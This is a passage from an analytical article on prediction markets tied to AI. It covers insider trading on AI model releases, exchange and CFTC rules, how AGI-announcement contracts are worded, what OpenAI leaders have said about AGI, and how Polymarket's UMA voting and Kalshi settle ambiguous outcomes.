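People with inside knowledge can profit without casting votes. Employees of an AI company may know when its next model is coming out and how it did in private testing. The release date alone can be valuable, since several winning models have joined Arena just before the check. In mid-October 2026, someone at Google who knew that Carbon was due on the 29th would have had good reason to buy. Arena's staff can see a new model's votes before the public sees its score.

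OpenAI has fired an employee over trading of this sort. The employee had used confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket, according to an internal message quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which excerpts a 2026 Wired report. OpenAI did not disclose which trades were involved.

Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events, such as the release dates of GPT-5 and Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. This looks suspicious, but Unusual Whales selected positions for signs such as new accounts and large bets, and some may have belonged to outsiders who guessed well. There may also be fewer traders than wallets, since one person can own several.

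In the largest known case, federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering in May 2026. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that he used confidential search data to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. The bets were on Google's list of the year's top searches, not on AI models. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that regulates Kalshi, filed a civil complaint the same day as the criminal charges.

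### What the rules forbid

Kalshi treats Arena's staff more strictly than the AI companies' staff. Rule 5.17(y), quoted in Kalshi's *Notice of Disciplinary Action*, bars employees and affiliates of a "Source Agency" from trading on any contract that the agency's data settles. Insiders at other organizations are barred if they have access to material nonpublic information. Both bans also appear on Solflare's listing for *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena?*, a Kalshi market on Arena scores. A receptionist who has heard nothing about upcoming models could therefore trade in that market if she worked at OpenAI, but not if she worked at Arena. According to the law firm Seward & Kissel, another rule, 5.17(z), covers people who decide or influence the outcome. Read literally, it could apply to anyone who votes on Arena, though Kalshi has so far used it in a case about YouTube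 videos.

In that case, from February 2026, Kalshi fined and suspended an editor who worked for the YouTuber MrBeast and had bet on the content of his videos. CBS News' *Kalshi fines and suspends MrBeast employee for insider trading* reports that Kalshi's surveillance team noticed the editor's "near-perfect trading success" on unlikely outcomes. Polymarket also bans insider trading, as Gil reported in July 2026. Its public ledger shows every trade but identifies traders only by wallet, so outsiders can spot a suspicious pattern more easily than name the person behind it.

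US law doesn't forbid all trading on private knowledge. In a case about bets on the president's speeches, the CFTC found that a teleprompter operator had used non-public information in breach of a duty of trust and confidence, according to Global Relay's *President’s teleprompter fined for Kalshi trades*. An AI company's employees usually owe their employer such a duty, but a hobbyist who recognizes an unreleased Google model on Arena from its style, and concludes that a release is near, probably has no such duty to anyone.

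The Commodity Exchange Act separately requires regulated exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The CFTC has begun to apply this standard to particular kinds of bets. In September 2026 it warned exchanges that markets on whether someone will say certain words or attend an event carry a heightened risk of manipulation, which exchanges must address before listing them, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. A leaderboard that anyone can vote on raises a similar problem, but it is not among the CFTC's examples.

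Other recent rules affect these markets less directly. The CFTC's final rule of 4 December 2026 concerns contracts tied to terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). A bet on an AI ranking does not obviously belong to any of these categories. Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that exchanges will also have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. This should make it easier to link bets to AI company employees on CFTC-regulated exchanges, but most of the money in the best-model markets is on Polymarket's main site, which is not meant for Americans. A bill in Congress, the BETS OFF Act, would go further and ban bets on events where "an individual knows or controls the outcome".

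### Does inside knowledge make prices better?

Some defenders see informed trading as a benefit. If an engineer knows a strong model is about to appear and bets on its maker, the price rises and everyone gets a better forecast. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, made this argument in 2025, saying that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

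Such trades do push the price in the direction the argument claims, but insiders make money only while the price is wrong, so they have a reason to buy quietly and to wait until they are sure. In the Google case, according to Fortune (2026), Spagnuolo allegedly bet on the singer d4vd as the year's most searched person even when the market price implied a chance near zero, so anyone watching the price then would have learned almost nothing from the trades. The new wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser appeared less than two days before the launch, so even if their owners were insiders, the public got very little warning.

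Inside information can also be out of date. According to Fortune, Spagnuolo first bet on Kendrick Lamar and switched only when Google's internal data changed. Other traders who expect to lose to insiders may offer worse prices or stop trading, and a market with fewer traders gives less reliable forecasts.

The argument fails completely for vote rigging. A trader who bets on a company and then rigs the leaderboard in its favor also moves the price toward the eventual result, but the forecast becomes more accurate only because the rigging has made the ranking less accurate. In the Spotify case, 2.5% may have been a good estimate of the song's chances if only real listeners had counted.

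Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues instead that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The MrBeast case supports his argument, since Kalshi's own surveillance caught the editor. In the Spotify case, a customer raised the alarm publicly, but the correction still came after Kalshi had paid.

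## What the markets on an AGI announcement measure

The AGI contracts pay if a company announces that it has achieved AGI. None of them defines the term or sets a test, and no leaderboard settles them. Insiders at OpenAI might learn the next Arena ranking early, but OpenAI's leaders can decide the result of the AGI markets themselves with a one-sentence announcement.

Contracts differ in how clear the announcement has to be. Under Polymarket's rules, reproduced in ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), the contract pays if OpenAI or "an official representative of the company" announces by 31 December 2026 that it has created AGI. The primary source is official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts, and the rules don't cover conflicts between the two. ClearMarket, which grades how clearly such rules are written,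 gave these a C, partly because of that gap. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* page rated the same market low risk.

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI is shorter. According to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* listing, it pays if OpenAI announces that it has "attained AGI" by the deadline, and the only source it names is OpenAI.

Kalshi also has a contract that covers any company, with much stricter wording. Under the rules on Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* page, the company must officially and explicitly announce that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. The company can be public or private, but at least two news organizations from a list of about twenty must have covered it. The rules list "company" as a source along with the news organizations, so Kalshi's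 ban on trading by a source's employees, read literally, would cover everyone who works at OpenAI.

### What OpenAI's leaders have said

OpenAI's leaders have come close to claiming AGI several times. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on his blog that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. In early 2026, according to the blog post *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*, he told Forbes: "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it." Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, publicly disagreed, and Altman then described his remark as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". Both OpenAI contracts were still trading at 12 to 15 cents that spring, so neither Polymarket nor Kalshi had treated the remark as an announcement.

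In July 2026 Altman claimed that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Many people would consider that a bigger claim than AGI, but none of the three contracts mentions a singularity. A month later, in interviews for TIME's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), he gave the end of 2026 as the date for AGI. The newsletter Latent Space, in *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026), took him to mean that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December. Neither a forecast nor a declaration kept inside OpenAI would satisfy any of the contracts.

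OpenAI came closest to announcing AGI on 3 September 2026, when it launched its model GPT-6 Astra. At a press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." When a reporter asked during the briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

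Reporters disagreed about what they had heard:

- Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took it as a claim that Astra qualifies as AGI.
- Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that according to OpenAI the model "likely marks the onset" of AGI.
- Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported only that it might represent AGI.
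- Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI, though Brockman personally thought "we're there".

No is the better reading of the Polymarket market, though it is open to dispute. Brockman gave a personal opinion about a term he called a "gray, fuzzy thing", and he passed up a direct invitation to make it official. The press coverage was also too divided to be a consensus. Someone holding Yes could still argue that a company's president, speaking at the company's own briefing, is an official representative, and that some credible outlets reported an announcement.

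A week earlier, a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, tested the any-company contract. He said on an earnings call that for many tasks "we" could be said to have achieved AGI, according to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026). The verb "achieved" and the noun "AGI" fit the contract, but Huang limited the claim to many tasks, and "we" could mean the whole industry.

The table shows how each statement fares on a plain reading of the rules.

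| Statement | Polymarket, OpenAI | Kalshi, OpenAI | Kalshi, any company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, early 2026: "basically have built AGI, or very close to it" | Weak case for Yes | Weak case for Yes | No |
| Altman, July 2026: the singularity has arrived | No | No | No |
| Huang, August 2026: AGI achieved for many tasks | Not about OpenAI | Not about OpenAI | Weak case for Yes |
| Brockman, September 2026: "the AGI era" | Arguable, probably No | Probably No | No |

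Neither exchange is known to have paid out on Brockman's remarks, and no formal dispute over them has come to light. Two months later, in November, a clip of Altman at a conference run by the news site Semafor spread online as proof that he had declared AGI. 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026) explained that he had said nearly the opposite. Asked whether OpenAI's AI could now improve itself, he said that self-improvement, like AGI, had no clear threshold, so nobody could name the day it arrived. He added that AI was helping OpenAI build its next models, but was "absolutely not" designing them without human supervision.

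### The case for betting on announcements

Defenders of these contracts can cite Altman's answer. If AGI has no clear starting point, a contract on AGI itself would need a judge to choose one, and traders would be betting on the judge's view of what counts as AGI. An announcement has a date, a speaker and a text that anyone can read. It could also affect share prices and government policy even if it were wrong, and some traders may want to insure themselves against those effects.

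The argument works well for Kalshi's any-company wording, under which traders know in advance what a company must say. It works less well for Polymarket's, because journalists who attended the same briefing disagreed about whether they had heard an announcement.

Even a clear announcement can be wrong. Huang's remark came with news of a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI plays unfamiliar games without being told the rules. According to 新智元, Nvidia had taken Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% by itself, and added a lasting memory and a supervisor program that steered it away from dead ends. François Chollet, who created the test, replied that Nvidia had solved only the public demonstration games, not the benchmark itself. If Huang had dropped the words "for many tasks" and spoken clearly for Nvidia, the any-company contract could have paid despite Chollet's objection.

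A company can also build AGI and not announce it, perhaps because it wants to keep the system for its own use, dislikes the term or worries about how governments would react. All three contracts would then pay nothing, however capable the system was. For example, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), Altman predicted on 2 December that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. If he were right but OpenAI described the models only in those words, anyone who had bet on an AGI announcement would still lose.

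### OpenAI's reasons to make or avoid the claim

OpenAI's charter, as Franzen quotes it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more demanding than most uses of the term but still leaves OpenAI a lot of room for interpretation. The charter doesn't specify how to count kinds of work, how much supervision is compatible with autonomy or who should do the measuring. The contracts don't hold OpenAI to this definition.

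For years, an AGI declaration mattered financially mainly because of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft's license covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, so a declaration could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable products. According to documents leaked in December 2024, the two companies had agreed a year earlier to define AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit.

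In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, replacing the board's decision. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI. An announcement alone was now worth much less to OpenAI, but it could still have settled the prediction markets, since none of the three contracts requires a panel's verification.

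The companies removed the trigger in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress. Brockman was referring to this change when he told reporters that the term no longer had a contractual trigger.

The change removed a reason to declare AGI, but it also made the word safer to use, because a careless remark could no longer set off a dispute over billions of dollars. The limited price record suggests that prices barely changed. Kalshi's contract on an AGI announcement by OpenAI before 2027 was at 15% in early April, and Polymarket's was at 14% in mid-May.

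OpenAI's remaining reason to announce AGI is mostly publicity. 新智元 argued that Altman has to invoke AGI before OpenAI goes public in 2027, because a profitable rival worth twice as much may go public first. Siegler called AGI a marketing term and saw no downside for OpenAI in using it that way. A specific claim would carry legal risk, however, because investors can sue over misleading statements and a formal declaration would give them something definite to challenge. It would also lead people to ask whether OpenAI can control what it has built. *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Altman says the company is already slowing parts of its development because capabilities are outpacing safeguards.

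"Welcome to the AGI era" suits a company in this position because it gets most of the headlines without making a testable claim. If OpenAI's incentives stay the same, more remarks like this seem likelier than a formal declaration, and the contracts handle such remarks worst.

### What the prices show

In late 2025, Kalshi and Polymarket traders gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026, according to The Information. The estimates were about the same the following spring.

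| Contract | Date of price | Deadline | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI | Mid-May 2026 | End of 2026 | 14% |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | 3 June 2026 | End of 2026 | 12% |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | Early April 2026 | End of 2026 | 15% |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | Early April 2026 | End of 2027 | 26% |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | Early April 2026 | End of 2029 | 44% |
| Kalshi, any company | Early June 2026 | End of 2028 | 64% |
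| Kalshi, any company | Early June 2026 | End of 2029 | 71% |
| Kalshi, any company | Early June 2026 | End of 2030 | 73% |

All of these prices are from before Astra's launch, so they can't show how traders took Brockman's remarks.

Some of these estimates came from markets with very little trading. Orrery recorded $10 of trading on an AGI contract over 24 hours in mid-May. By 3 June, ClearMarket had recorded about $78,000 of trading on Polymarket's AGI contract since it opened, compared with $22.3 million on Polymarket's best-model market in June alone. The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's newest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week around the time of the late 2025 estimates.

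A market this small gives well-informed people little reason to correct a bad price. Suppose a trader was certain in June that OpenAI would not announce AGI in 2026. Buying No at 88 cents would earn an attractive return of about 14% by the end of the year. But Orrery put the market's liquidity, roughly the money available to trade against, at only $9,100. Even if the trader could spend $5,000 without moving the price, the profit would be only about $680. So the difference between a 12% and a 14% chance means very little, though traders would probably have bought Yes if the true chance were 60%.

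The any-company prices are also a little odd. They imply that if no company had announced AGI by the end of 2029, the chance of an announcement in 2030 would be only about 7% (2 points out of the remaining 29). The same calculation for 2029 gives 19%. Perhaps traders thought that companies that had stayed silent that long would have a reason to continue. An equally likely explanation is that few people were trading contracts that tie up their money for over four years.

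Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has markets on AGI itself. In late 2025, its traders gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2036 and made Google DeepMind the favorite to develop it first, according to The Information. Kalshi's figures put the chance that some company would announce AGI before 2031 at 73%. If both estimates were right, there was at least a 23% chance of an announcement at least five years too early.

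That calculation shouldn't carry much weight. The two figures are about half a year apart, in a period of fast progress, and they come from different groups of traders. Manifold's traders also risk no money, and someone still has to decide what counts as AGI when their markets close. But the gap is in the direction a skeptic would expect, with AGI announced before it is achieved.

### Who decides an unclear case

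If OpenAI made a borderline statement, Polymarket's staff would not normally decide the outcome. Polymarket relies on UMA, a blockchain system in which people post answers to questions and back them with money. The process has several steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer, such as Yes, and puts up a bond, typically $750. ClearMarket notes that only approved proposers can do this for the AGI contract.
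2. Anyone can challenge the answer within about two hours by putting up a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the contract pays.
3. After a first challenge, the question starts again with a new proposal.
4. If someone challenges that one too, holders of the UMA token vote. Each token counts as a vote, and holders who vote with the majority gain at the expense of those who don't.

These rewards encourage holders to vote for the answer they expect others to choose, which is usually the obvious one. When no answer is obvious, they may follow rumors or the largest holders. Voters can also bet on the outcome themselves.

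A Polymarket market that also relied on a consensus of credible reporting led to a dispute in 2025. Traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. In June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several major news outlets called a suit. After challenges, UMA holders voted No on the market, which had more than $200 million of trading. Traders accused large token holders of voting to protect their own bets. The voters could answer that the press had not been unanimous, but coverage of Brockman's briefing would not be unanimous either.

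A price of 12% on Polymarket therefore combines a forecast about OpenAI with a forecast about UMA's voters. Two traders could both pay that price while disagreeing widely about how likely OpenAI is to say something dramatic about AGI. One might expect a 12% chance of a formal declaration and no chance that anything vaguer would count. The other might expect a 5% chance of a formal declaration and a 35% chance of a borderline one, which voters would accept one time in five (5% + 35% × 20% = 12%).

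Kalshi decides unclear cases itself, and it can settle a contract at a value between Yes and No. It did this after the Super Bowl in February 2026, when traders had bet on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the halftime show. She appeared on stage and danced, but it was unclear whether this counted as a performance. Kalshi paid 26 cents on Yes and 74 cents on No, based on the last price before trading stopped. A trader who had bought Yes at 10 cents made money, while one who had bought it at 60 cents lost more than half of what they paid.

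Splitting the dollar is a sensible compromise when nobody can say who was right, and it avoids a vote by people who may have their own bets. But settling an AGI contract this way would be strange. If OpenAI said something ambiguous while Yes traded at 15 cents, and Kalshi settled at that price, Yes holders would receive 15 cents because other traders had thought the contract was worth that much. This is less likely with the any-company contract, because many ambiguous cases already settle as No under its list of excluded phrases.
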